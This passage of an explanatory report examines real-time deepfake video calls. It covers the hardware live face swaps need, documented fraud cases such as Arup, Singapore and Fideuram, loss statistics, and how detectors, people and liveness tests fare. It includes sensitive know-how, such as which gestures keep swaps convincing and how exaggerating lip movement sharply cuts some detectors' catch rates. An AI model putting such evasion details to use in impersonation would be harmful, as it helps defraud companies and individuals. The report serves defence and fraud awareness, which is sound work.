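| Avatar driven by sound | *AVTR-1* | One RTX 4060 Ti | 31 frames a second | 0.10 s |
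| Avatar driven by sound, large model | *Live Avatar* | Five H100 chips | 45 frames a second | About 3 s |

The RTX 4060 Ti is a mid-range gaming card. On the slightly weaker RTX 4060, AVTR-1 needed 232 milliseconds to make 200 milliseconds of video, which is slightly too slow for real time. Newer cards close such gaps quickly. *Inverting the Streaming-Diffusion Bottleneck* (2026) reports that one model that edits the whole picture ran at 30 frames a second on an RTX 3090 Ti, 55 on a 4090 and 74 on a 5090.

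Resolution is a tighter limit for models that draw the entire frame. Most interactive video models work at 480p, and *FastFrames* (2026) found that moving to 720p raised the delay significantly, even on powerful data-centre chips. A face swap largely avoids the problem because it generates only the face. The Brno researchers' swaps ran on a 720p webcam picture at 30 frames a second, using one RTX 5080. However, the version of InSwapper they used draws a face only 128 pixels square, which the software then has to enlarge. In a close-up, this can leave the skin softer than the hair around it.

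### Head turns, hands and changing light

Extreme head angles are difficult for several reasons. When a face turns to the side, half of its landmarks disappear and the alignment becomes unreliable. The reference photographs usually show the target from the front, so the generator has little information about the profile. The edge of the mask also runs along the nose and cheek, with the background right behind them. Scammers used to work around such limits. Belshaw's *Real-time deepfake videos for fun and exploitation* quotes a WIRED report that describes phones fixed on stands to keep them still and ring lights to keep the lighting favourable.

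Turning the head to the side still reveals a face swap more often than most other movements do. Firc and colleagues list the remaining faults of live tools as flicker, errors at the mask's edge, a face that drifts away from the target at extreme angles, and failures around objects. In their experiment, head turns tended to make swaps from both programs easier to detect, but the differences between gestures were uncertain because there were only six volunteers.

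Face-swapping software now handles a hand over the face much better than it used to. Older software tended to paint the new face over the fingers or smear the two together. The occlusion mask now leaves the real hand in place, and developers can also train for the problem, as Google did by adding synthetic hands and sunglasses to its examples. In 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter describes a Teams call with a man who was wearing the reporter's own face. Using a gaming laptop and commercial software, the man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin without breaking the illusion. Huxiu's *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, adds that an earlier demonstration survived a hand over the mouth and eyes, and that the software calls for an RTX 4080. These were the seller's demonstrations, but the Brno experiment gave a similar result, with FaceFusion's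 swaps harder to detect when the face was covered than when the person sat still.

How well a face swap handles changing light is harder to judge. The generator has to work out how the light falls on the impostor's face and reproduce it on a differently shaped one. If it does this separately for each frame, small errors appear as flicker. Luo and colleagues measured lighting errors of 0.25 for InSwapper and 0.24 for StreamingSwap, against 0.51 for the diffusion model they started from. Their test videos were film-like footage, not faces lit by sudden flashes. If a caller's screen flashed red, a swap with StreamingSwap's delay would show the red on the false face about two seconds late at best.

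Lyu argues that flicker and warping around the eyes and jawline no longer reliably reveal a deepfake. This is truer of video prepared in advance than of live swaps, where the Brno researchers still found such faults. But Lyu also notes that deepfakes are already good enough to fool most people on low-resolution calls. Unstable connections can also hide obvious flaws, according to the WIRED report. A weak connection can cause much the same smears and frozen patches in an honest caller's video.

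## What the fraud cases show

Anyone with a gaming computer can now swap a face during a call. But the fraudsters behind the two best-documented fake meetings, in Hong Kong in 2024 and Singapore in 2026, relied mainly on recordings, and the thieves who took €95 million from an Italian private bank in 2026 seem to have used no video. The evidence of live face swaps comes mostly from romance scams and job interviews, where the other person expects a conversation.

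### Meetings built from recordings

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer. The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech* reported that the email asked for a transaction. According to the police, the employee suspected phishing because the message mentioned secrecy, but dropped the suspicion after a video conference with people who looked and sounded like colleagues. Everyone else in the meeting was fake. The employee then made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (roughly US$26 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

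The fraudsters in the Arup case used prerecorded video, according to police, although people often cite the case as proof that criminals can run a live deepfake meeting. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that the fraudsters had found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and imitated their voices. The videos involved no dialogue with the employee, Chan said in remarks reported at the time by HKFP, a Hong Kong news site.

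The Singapore case is the better documented of the two, because police obtained footage of the meeting. A businessman received a WhatsApp message from an account with a profile photograph of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to meet Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email from a Proton address, which anyone can create, then asked him for urgent funding related to the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. It included a forged letter, with the prime minister's signature, guaranteeing repayment within 15 business days. The businessman signed a non-disclosure agreement, joined a Zoom meeting and then transferred at least S$4.9 million to a company's bank account. On 14 May 2026 he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet and learned that he had been scammed, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government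 Officials* (2026).

A businessman joined a Zoom meeting that appeared to include Singapore's president, its prime minister, central bank staff, Canada's foreign minister and people from the investment company BlackRock. The officials gave a briefing on the Strait of Hormuz, and the prime minister acknowledged the businessman's attendance in closing remarks. A man posing as a lawyer then contacted the businessman separately and persuaded him to pay. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* reports that the speakers' lips did not match their words, all the speech came through one account, and a distorted background partly hid the Zoom logo. Police concluded that the fraudsters had laid false speech over recorded video.

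Only the prime minister's closing remarks look like interaction. The fraudsters could have prepared them beforehand, since they had chosen their guest in advance and knew his name. Police call the clip a deepfake but have not said when the fraudsters made it.

Recordings suit a meeting of this size. A live version would have needed a performer for each speaker, or one performer switching between faces, and any lag or flicker would have shown. A guest at a briefing by ministers also has little reason to interrupt, so the lack of conversation seems natural. The businessman could in principle have seen the faults that police found. But in Shin Min Daily News' *Police release deepfake video footage and teach public the “3A Method”* (2026), Victor Keong, a lecturer at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, said that lip movements, blinking and lighting are hard to judge in a high-pressure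 live call. He advised people to look at the circumstances, such as a free email address or a demand for secrecy.

The one meeting was worth almost as much to the fraudsters as dozens of simpler scams combined. In early May, the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Government Officials Impersonation Scams Involving Cash Transfers Or Deposits* (2026) reported at least 68 cases since April in which callers posing as officials had victims hand over bank cards or deposit cash. Losses totalled at least S$5.4 million, or about S$79,000 a case. Ordinary email fraud can target even larger sums. Fintech News Singapore reported that two email schemes at about the same time targeted local companies for more than US$40 million combined.

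An earlier Singapore case was similar. In March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, who asked for help with a confidential restructuring. The director joined a Zoom call that seemed to include the chief executive, and sent about US$499,000. When the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, the director became suspicious and alerted the bank, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment. Police said that the fraudsters had used deepfakes on the call, but their account does not make clear whether software generated the faces live.

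### Calls that required a conversation

Romance scams depend on conversation, so recordings are less useful. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people accused of taking US$46 million from men in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore. Lo reported in *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* that recruits included digital media graduates, who helped build fake cryptocurrency trading platforms. The group contacted men on social media and sent AI-generated photographs of attractive women. When a man asked for a video call, software changed the scammer's face and voice to match the woman in the photographs. Police said this made the victims trust the women completely.

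That description implies a live face swap, and it would be hard to keep up a courtship with prepared clips. But the police did not name the software, and press reports of their account include no recording of a call. It is also unclear how long the calls lasted or whether the face ever slipped. Criminals could certainly buy deepfake software. The Record reported that the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime had found more than ten suppliers selling it on Telegram to criminal groups in Southeast Asia.

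Job interviews also require answers to unexpected questions. In 2022 the FBI warned employers about applicants for remote work whose lips did not match their voices on video. But the best-known case may not have involved a false face on camera. In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise fraud, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity. In each of four video interviews, its recruiters confirmed that the candidate looked like the photograph on the application, but the fraudster had supplied that photograph, a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 found out when the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software.

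The Polish security company Vidoc gave clearer evidence of a live face swap in early 2025. Its co-founder, Dawid Moczadło, was interviewing a job applicant whose face looked wrong and asked him to hold a hand in front of it. The applicant refused, and Moczadło ended the call. The applicant had been answering questions, so at least part of the picture had to follow a live person. Newer face-swapping software might well pass the hand test.

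### Fake chief executives and fake lawyers

The largest case from the second half of 2026 involves voices more than faces. On 5 November, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three men accused of taking more than $129 million from companies around the world. Police in Spain and Britain had arrested them between June and September, and extradition requests are pending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" in the title means AI. No court has yet tested the allegations.

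Prosecutors allege that the group often targeted accounting departments. An employee would receive an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential deal. A phone or video call followed, in which AI mimicked the chief executive's voice "and sometimes the image", according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Some approaches came through electronic signature services such as DocuSign. The fake chief executive then referred the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm and gave the payment instructions. One of the accused allegedly kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call". Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reported that it included arguments for not discussing the matter with colleagues.

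The Justice Department did not name the software or explain how the imitation worked, so it is again unproved that the imitation was live, although a telephone conversation is hard to conduct with recordings. Reporters also disagree about how the men impersonated the lawyers. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, wrote that they used AI to look and sound like the lawyers, while Palmer (2026), in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks*, found it unclear whether they had simply posed as lawyers over the phone. The difference may have mattered little, because an employee who has never spoken to a lawyer cannot compare the caller's voice with the real one.

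In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a law firm then confirmed the request. The chairman told his finance department to pay, and €95 million went to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong. These details come from unnamed sources quoted in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. The fraudsters also supplied 11 forged documents, according to the French article *Des escrocs ont utilisé un deepfake vocal généré par IA*. Neither article mentions video.

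Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad, who helped recover about €53 million. About €36 million is still missing after the thieves moved it through several countries and into cryptocurrency. These two figures leave about €6 million of the stolen money unexplained. The year before, fraudsters imitating an Italian minister's voice persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million, all of which the authorities recovered.

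### The missing checks

Several victims sought confirmation, but from people the fraudsters had chosen. The Arup employee doubted an email but trusted a meeting that the same criminals had arranged. Fideuram's chairman heard from a lawyer as well as a chief executive. In the American case, the lawyer seemed to be an independent professional who would know if the deal were false. Each contact made the story more convincing without adding independent evidence, and the demand for secrecy kept the victim away from colleagues who could have provided it.

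| Case | Was the false picture live? | What persuaded the victim | The check that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | No, according to police | Several familiar colleagues in one meeting | A call to the chief financial officer on a known number |
| Singapore businessman, 2026 | Mostly recorded; closing remarks uncertain | Senior officials, a guarantee letter and a lawyer | A call to the Cabinet Secretary's office before paying |
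| Singapore finance director, 2025 | Unproved | The chief executive's presence and a confidential restructuring | A call to either executive before the first payment |
| Hong Kong romance ring, 2024 | Probably, but unproved | Video calls whenever the victim asked | An independent check on the trading platform |
| KnowBe4, 2024 | Apparently a real face | A face that matched the application | A photograph from a source other than the applicant |
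| American indictment, 2024–2026 | Unproved; sometimes voice only | A chief executive and a lawyer who confirmed each other | Contact details from the company's own records |
| Fideuram, 2026 | No video mentioned | A message, a lawyer's voice and forged documents | A call to Intesa's chief executive on a known number |

A call-back could expose most of these frauds, because the criminals were imitating real people who could deny making the request. It would do little for the victims of the romance ring, since the women did not exist and the only number to call belonged to the scammers. Those victims needed to check whether a licensed company ran the trading platform.

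The Fideuram case also shows a weakness in checks on the person who gives a payment order. The finance department received its instructions from the real chairman, who believed they were legitimate and would have confirmed them if the department had called him back. Any company that checks only whether an employee really ordered a payment has the same weakness.

### Attempts that failed

Most attempts probably fail, and few become public. The accused men in the American case targeted thousands of companies, according to court documents. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists the losses prosecutors itemised for six victims, which range from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. The six lost about $31.9 million, an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, the $129 million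 total implies about 24 successful frauds. That is around 1% of the companies if the group approached 2,000, and less if it approached more. The number of victims could be higher if the unnamed companies lost less.

Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, describes a failed attempt at a New York investment firm in October 2024. An employee received a message in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal and contacted the supposed lawyer. The employee then authorised a $2.85 million transfer, but the firm's operations department had the power to hold the payment and stopped it.

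In 2024, fraudsters created a WhatsApp account with a photograph of Mark Read, then chief executive of the advertising group WPP, and used it to set up a Microsoft Teams meeting. The Guardian reported that they played YouTube footage and a cloned voice while posing as Read in the meeting's chat window. They asked an agency head to set up a new business, apparently to obtain money and personal details, but the staff involved did not fall for it.

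In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and then a call in a good imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller, who was using software to copy Vigna's voice, did not know the answer and hung up. A question like this would also have exposed the recordings used against Arup.

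### What the loss totals count

The FBI published its first figures on AI in its Internet Crime Report for 2025. Its complaint centre received 22,364 complaints that "contained references to artificial intelligence", with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in all, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Complaints that mentioned AI therefore made up about 2% of the total and 4% of the losses.

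Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, or about 71%. Losses to all investment scams, with or without AI, were $8.6 billion. *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* (iTnews) reports these figures and the FBI's warning that its AI counts may be too low. SecureWorld (2026), a security news site, went further, calling the $893 million in AI losses "a floor, not a ceiling".

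Complaint figures probably undercount AI fraud. Many victims never complain, and companies may prefer to keep quiet. Those who do complain won't mention AI if they didn't notice it, which is more likely when the fake is good. Victims abroad mostly report to their own police, so a case like Arup's would normally appear in Hong Kong's statistics.

But the FBI's figure could also be too high as a measure of AI fraud, because it depends on what victims write. A victim of a fake "AI trading robot" may mention AI even if the criminals used none. Another may mistake an ordinary impostor's call for a deepfake. When AI did play a part, the figure includes the whole loss, however small that part was, so it doesn't distinguish a scammer who used a chatbot to polish an email from one who used a deepfaked face for an hour.

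A count of complaints can miss many AI frauds and also include complaints that aren't about AI fraud. Suppose criminals use AI in 50,000 frauds, one victim in five complains, and half of those who complain realise that AI was involved. That gives 5,000 correct complaints. If another 17,000 people mention AI for some other reason, the count comes to 22,000, about what the FBI recorded. The true number of AI frauds would be more than twice the count, yet more than three quarters of the counted complaints wouldn't be about AI fraud. Nobody knows the real proportions, and none of the published totals separates live video from cloned voices, generated photographs or written messages.

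Security companies' totals need more caution because these companies sell protection against the problem they measure. Palmer cites an estimate by Surfshark, which sells privacy software, that losses from deepfake fraud rose from $35 million in 2020 to over $1 billion in 2025. The 2020 figure matches the amount stolen in a single crime that year, when thieves cloned a company director's voice to deceive a bank manager, as Forbes reported in 2021. If that case makes up most or all of the 2020 total, part of the increase comes from incomplete counting in 2020.

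Tallies of publicised cases also depend on when each case becomes public. Prosecutors say the American scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, but they revealed its total only in November 2026. Fideuram lost its money in February, and the public heard about it in September. Sorting losses by the date of the news would show a sudden rise in late 2026, although much of the money was lost long before.

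## Detecting synthetic video from picture and sound

Passive detection means judging whether video is synthetic from the picture and sound alone, without asking the caller to do anything. A company can run it through a whole meeting, and honest callers need not notice. The result is mainly evidence of fidelity, because the software looks for signs that a model generated the face or voice. It is poor evidence of identity or presence. A perfect detector would flag Marta if she joined a call through her own avatar, but it would pass a genuine recording of her from last month.

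### Seams, flicker, pulse, lips and gaze

*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) divides detectors into two families. Error-based detectors search the pixels for a generator's mistakes. Biometric detectors measure something a living person does that a fake may fail to copy, such as blushing or looking at the person who is speaking.

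The best-known error is the seam at the edge of a swapped face. Noise, sharpness and colour may change along the jaw even where a viewer sees no seam. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found detection easiest for DeepFaceLab, the swapping program that generates only the face, with 93.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 81.8% and 79.3% for two programs that redraw the face and background together, which leaves less of a boundary to find.

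Other errors show up in the frequencies of an image, meaning how much of it is coarse shapes and how much is fine, repeating detail. Most generators start from a small image and enlarge it, which can leave a faint regular pattern. Flicker is the equivalent error over time. A detector can find it by comparing neighbouring frames for skin changes not caused by the head's movement.

Each heartbeat imperceptibly changes the colour of the face as blood flows through it, and pulse detectors recover the rhythm by averaging many pixels over several seconds. Early detectors treated a missing or inconsistent pulse as a sign of forgery. Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues weakened that idea in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), which found realistic heartbeats in deepfakes, inherited from the videos that drove them. In a live face swap, the impostor's own pulse can also partly carry over into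 the fake.

A detector can compare a speaker's lips with the sound. Speakers close their lips for *m*, *b* and *p*, so a caller who says "payment" with an open mouth looks suspicious. This cue could have exposed the fake Zoom meeting in Singapore, where police noticed that the lips and words did not match. The comparison is less reliable when a wireless headset delays an honest caller's sound.

Kohler and colleagues tried to detect face swaps from gaze, using a method that is possible only on a call. The calling software has access to what is on the caller's screen, so it can estimate which part of the other person's face the caller is looking at. People usually look at their partner's face more when listening than when speaking, and the researchers expected a face swap to distort this pattern. They recorded conversations of about 11 minutes with volunteers, kept 47, and ran them through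 two face-swapping programs. Their model then analyzed one minute at a time, using the distance from the estimated point of gaze to six points on the partner's face and a record of who was speaking.

The model was right 82% of the time on average, but its accuracy was 99% on FaceShifter and 73% on DeepFaceLive. FaceShifter works from one photograph and produced eyes that moved too little. The collection contains two fakes for every genuine recording. If the test kept those proportions, a program that always answered "fake" would have scored 67%.

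The gaze estimates were off by about 42 millimetres on average, and slight glare on glasses made them wildly wrong. The researchers also warn that the model could misclassify people with a squint, or people whose social differences affect where they look. Windows' gaze correction would presumably cause problems too.

### Training and unfamiliar fakes

Developers train most detectors by showing a neural network thousands of clips labelled "real" or "fake" and adjusting it until it gives the fakes higher scores. They then set a score above which the software raises an alert. Nobody tells the network which differences matter, so it uses any that separate the real clips from the fakes. In one audio collection, a short silence at the start of the fake recordings was enough to identify them.

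In *When Stillness Looks Fake*, Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortcut that is important for calls. They ran 16 published detectors on real conversations and compared each person's scores while speaking and while silent. In 470 two-person conversations from YouTube, every detector tended to give people higher fake scores when they were silent. With thresholds adjusted to those conversations, the typical detector flagged 7.4% of the silent four-second clips as fake and 2.8% of the speaking ones.

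The likely cause is FaceForensics++, a standard training dataset of 1,000 real YouTube videos and 4,000 fakes made by four methods. All 16 detectors were trained on its real videos. In most of the fakes, the lips move less than in the real videos, and only about ten of 2,142 real training clips had as little mouth movement as a typical listener. A network trained on this data can therefore learn to treat a still mouth as a sign of a fake.

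To test the explanation, the researchers retrained one detector on a single forgery method at a time. With the method that leaves the mouth unaltered, the bias against silent people almost disappeared. They also animated the lips of existing fakes. Increasing mouth movement from none to twice the natural amount cut one detector's detection rate from 93.5% to 50.3% and another's from 72.3% to 29.0%. Keeping the mouth still but open did not have this effect, so the detectors were responding to movement.

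The standard test could not reveal the problem, because its clips come from the same collection and share the same imbalance. When the researchers adjusted the last layer of eight detectors to remove most of the bias, the standard score moved by 0.12 points or less in seven of them. A correction that does not require retraining the rest of the network narrowed the gap in false alarms between silent and speaking people from 10.6 percentage points to 3.9, but it also made every corrected detector worse at catching fakes of people who are listening.

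Shortcuts like this help explain why detectors do well in the laboratory and badly elsewhere. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected deepfakes that circulated in 2024 and ran existing open-source detectors on them. AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images from its level on the academic datasets where researchers had first tested the same models. A detector that starts near an AUC of 1 and loses half of it does about as well as guessing, which gives 0.5, and many of these models did perform at about that level. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of trained forensic analysts.

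Newer systems have recovered some of the loss. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes one that reached an AUC of 0.822 on the same collection's 814 videos, compared with 0.79 for the best commercial detector in the original study and 0.63 for the best unmodified open-source model. It still misclassified 27% of the videos. The fakes date from 2024, and generators have since improved.

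Yang and colleagues assembled a newer collection that covers 26 forgery methods and includes clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. A detector called LAA-Net fell from 99% accuracy on its usual benchmark to 69% on the social media clips. The researchers calculate that 82% of existing collections rely on forgery techniques more than three years old. Detectors retrained on the new collection generally did well on the social media clips, with accuracy about 10% higher than before. But developers have to keep supplying new training data, because a criminal can switch to a new generator in an afternoon.

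### When honest processing looks like forgery

Detecting synthetic video is harder in calls than on social media, because nearly every honest stream has passed through software that removes, invents or redraws detail. This software often leaves the same kinds of marks as a deepfake. Google Meet's touch-up may leave a seam around the face, as a face swap does. A virtual background adds another boundary around the hair and shoulders. Super resolution enlarges a small picture much as a generator does. Noise suppression rebuilds speech and may leave a voice unnaturally clean. The position paper *Deepfakes* (2025) argues that researchers need to rethink what counts as a "real" image. Calls illustrate the problem, because a detector whose "real" training examples are all untouched video has not been trained on footage like that of a normal meeting.

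Compression mostly erases the evidence that detectors need. *SynthForensics* (2026) compared detectors on the same videos at several levels of compression. On one set built from YouTube footage, the leading face detectors lost between 25 and 40 points of AUC between uncompressed and heavily compressed video, because the encoder discarded the fine traces they relied on. Three methods built for fully synthetic video lost nothing, but they were close to guessing even on uncompressed video. The losses were much smaller on a set of laboratory recordings, so a test on clean footage can make a detector look more robust than it is.

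Repeated compression makes detection even harder. In a call, the sender's encoder, a relay server and a recording system may each compress the picture. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) simulated up to 20 rounds of re-encoding, which defeated the detectors that rely on frequency patterns. Developers have tried to fix this with more elaborate frequency analysis, but *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) reports that one such design did not bring the expected improvement. It recommends training on real compression levels, though its experiments covered only older generators and a single round of compression.

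Retouching can make a detector flag more real faces as fake. Yang and colleagues applied common filters to real and fake faces and ran them through ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network adapted to detect fakes. It wrongly flagged 21.7% of the unfiltered real faces, already far too many for everyday use. The figure rose to 33.3% with slight skin smoothing and 35.0% with heavy brightening.

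Heavy smoothing gave a different result. The researchers write that it increased false alarms, but their own figures show the false alarm rate falling slightly, to 20.5%, while the share of fakes that the network missed rose from 27.1% to 39.3%. *Deceptive Beauty* (2025) also found that the effect depends on the detector. Error rates rose with the strength of the beauty filter in both networks it tested. In one, smoothing the real faces worsened detection and smoothing the fakes improved it, as one would expect if the network treated smooth skin as a sign of forgery.

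Camera effects can make detectors mistake even unretouched video for synthetic video. *Reality Perception Gap* compared ordinary real videos with real videos that showed effects such as a lens hunting for focus or the skew that a phone's sensor gives to fast movement. False alarms rose by 39 percentage points in one detector and 19.5 in another. Both detectors examine changes from frame to frame, which these effects disturb.

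| Honest condition | Detector | Change in false alarms, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Slight skin smoothing | ResNet50, tested by Yang and colleagues | +11.6 |
| Slight face brightening | ResNet50 | +9.2 |
| Heavy face brightening | ResNet50 | +13.3 |
| Heavy skin smoothing | ResNet50 | −1.2 |
| Camera effects | D3, tested in *Reality Perception Gap* | +39.0 |
| Camera effects | SPLIT | +19.5 |
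| Listening instead of speaking | Medians for 16 detectors, tested by Cascone and colleagues | +4.6 |

These figures come from different detectors and footage, so they can't be used to rank the effects. Yang and colleagues did not test virtual backgrounds or noise suppression, two of the most common changes in business calls. They tested the kind of filters people use on social media, which may be stronger than a calling app's touch-up.

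Fraunhofer has built a warning system for calls. In training, Steinebach's team deliberately damages both real and fake examples with compression, fluctuating quality and blur filters, so that the network cannot use these effects to tell the two apart. For the sound, the team used about 19,000 real recordings and 160,000 manipulated ones. The software runs on a laptop with a modern graphics card and 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, so confidential meetings don't have to be sent to outside servers.

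The system shows a probability that the call is a deepfake and leaves the decision to the person in the meeting, who is supposed to ask specific questions or call back on another channel. The design is sensible, but it is still a proof of concept, and Fraunhofer's description gives no false-alarm rate. Training of this kind also protects only against the effects that the developers thought to simulate, and the training data won't include new beauty filters or new face-swapping programs.

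### What an alert is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose one call in 100,000 is a deepfake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. In 10 million calls there are 100 fakes, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 99,999 genuine calls, so only about one alert in 1,000 is correct.

The general formula is

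share of alerts that are right = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*),

where *p* is the share of calls that are fake, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The same detector becomes far more useful when a company runs it only on calls where fraud is more likely, such as a surprise request for a transfer or an interview with an unknown applicant for a remote job. The table keeps *d* at 95% and *f* at 1% and changes only *p*.

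| Share of calls that are fake | Correct alerts per 10 million calls | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 99,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 950,000 | 90,000 | 91% |

Nobody knows the real share of fakes in any of these settings, so the rows are illustrations. A finance department might reasonably place surprise payment requests near the third row, where an alert is right about half the time. That is enough to justify a two-minute call to a known number, but not to accuse anyone.

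The calculation also assumes a much better detector than those in most published tests. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, ResNet50 caught 72.9% of the fakes and flagged 21.7% of the real faces as fake. With one fake in 100, only about 3% of its alerts would be right. If every caller used slight skin smoothing, the figure would fall to about 2%.

The lack of an alert is also useful evidence that a call is genuine, but only while the detection rate stays high. With one fake in 100 and the 95% detector, about one unflagged call in 2,000 is a fake. If an impostor halved the detection rate, as Cascone and colleagues did by exaggerating lip movement, it would be about one in 200. A clerk who reads "no alert" as "genuine" would be in more danger than the one-in-2,000 figure suggests, and possibly more than a clerk with no detector who calls back every time.

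Software that checks a long call continuously has many chances to be wrong. If an honest caller listens for half of a one-hour meeting, a detector that judges four seconds at a time would wrongly flag about 46 of the 900 clips, at the typical rates from Cascone and colleagues. The caller would be silent in nearly three quarters of those 46. A product therefore has to combine results from many clips before it shows a warning. Averaging removes random errors, but not errors that last for the whole call, such as those caused by a beauty filter or a poor camera.

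### How well people spot fakes unaided

People are not much better than chance at detecting synthetic video. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56% across all media and 57% for video. The uncertainty range for video included 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

In *Fooled Twice* (2021), Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra found that participants tended to mistake deepfakes for authentic videos and overestimated their ability to tell the difference. Neither warning them about the harm deepfakes do nor paying them for correct answers improved their accuracy.

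Participants in these experiments usually know that some clips are fake, and a victim does not, so fakes may be harder to spot on a real call. On the other hand, participants usually watch strangers and cannot ask them anything, whereas Marta's close colleague knows how she talks and can interrupt her. The Polish interviewer caught a face-swapped applicant by acting on a suspicion rather than studying the picture until he was certain.

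In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-Informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) tested more than 15,000 participants and found that ordinary viewers and a leading detection model were similarly accurate but made different mistakes. People who saw the model's prediction did better than either people or the model alone. When the model was wrong, however, its prediction often led people towards the wrong answer. In a live meeting, a false warning could likewise cast doubt on an honest caller, and the absence of a warning could reassure someone who was right to be suspicious.

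### Detection in Zoom and Teams

Zoom has announced deepfake risk detection, which it expects to release in December 2026. According to Sugue (2026), in *Zoom unveils AI governance tools for businesses users*, the feature will analyse video and sound in real time, look for content that someone may have altered outside Zoom, and flag possible deepfakes with a confidence indicator. Zoom suggests using it for recruitment, customer conversations and meetings. Zoom handles caller identity separately, with a badge for verified participants.

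The restriction to "outside Zoom" solves part of the problem of honest processing, because Zoom can identify and ignore changes made by its own software, such as a blurred background or an avatar. But effects added by Windows or a virtual camera reach Zoom by the same route as a face swap, so the detector will have to use the picture to tell them apart.

Microsoft is leaving deepfake detection in Teams to other companies. *Microsoft Teams Is Getting a New Way to Spot Deepfake Impostors* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that third-party detection would arrive in November. The Chinese report *微软Teams将允许第三方工具扫描会议内容，以检测深度伪造内容* (2026) said that the rollout would start in mid-November on Windows, Mac and the web, and that only certified tools could scan a meeting's sound and picture. According to *Microsoft Teams va vous avertir si un deepfake participe à votre réunion* (Loupia, 2026), Teams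 will show a warning when a participant seems to have a cloned voice or a generated face, but each company has to choose a supplier and authorise it to analyse its meetings. A company that wants protection for its most confidential calls must therefore let another company's software analyse them, which Fraunhofer's local version avoids.

As of early December 2026, the evidence for both features consists of announced schedules, not accounts of customers using them. Some companies need not wait, because a separate detection app from the security company Reality Defender already works inside Teams. Huang's *RealMeeting User Guide* explains how users can scan the participants in a live meeting and receive an alert if one of them is probably an AI-manipulated image or voice.

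Microsoft (2026) also scheduled a "Report a concern" button for release in Teams meetings between mid and late October, on by default. Participants can use it to report suspected impersonation during or after a call. Administrators receive the report with details of the meeting, and the participant can later mark the person as "Not a concern". Because the button doesn't rely on analysing the picture, it is useful against fakes that no detector has seen before, provided that a participant becomes suspicious and an administrator reads the report before any money is transferred.

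## Liveness tests and what they miss

A liveness test checks that a real person is in front of the camera at that moment. A passive detector can judge only what the caller happens to do, but many liveness tests rely on the viewer asking the caller to do something. Banks use liveness tests when a customer opens an account with a selfie and a passport, and some companies now sell them for meetings.

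Developers designed these tests mainly to stop presentation attacks. A passive liveness test looks for signs of a living, three-dimensional face in ordinary footage, such as blinking, small movements and depth, which a printed photograph lacks. An active test asks the user to do something, such as smile or turn their head, and checks the result. If the user can't predict the request, the test is a form of challenge-response.

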